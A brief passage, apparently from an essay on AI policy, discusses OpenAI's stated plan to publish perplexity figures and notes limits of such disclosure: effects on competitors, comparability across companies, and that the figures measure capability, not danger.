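OpenAI says it will publish its progress in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which would not require an evaluator to interpret. If the figures covered internal models and came out promptly, rivals would learn of a sudden advance before its release, which would shorten the deployment lag. Figures from different companies would be comparable only if every company tested its models on the same text and none had trained on it. They would also measure only how capable a model is,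 not how dangerous it is.
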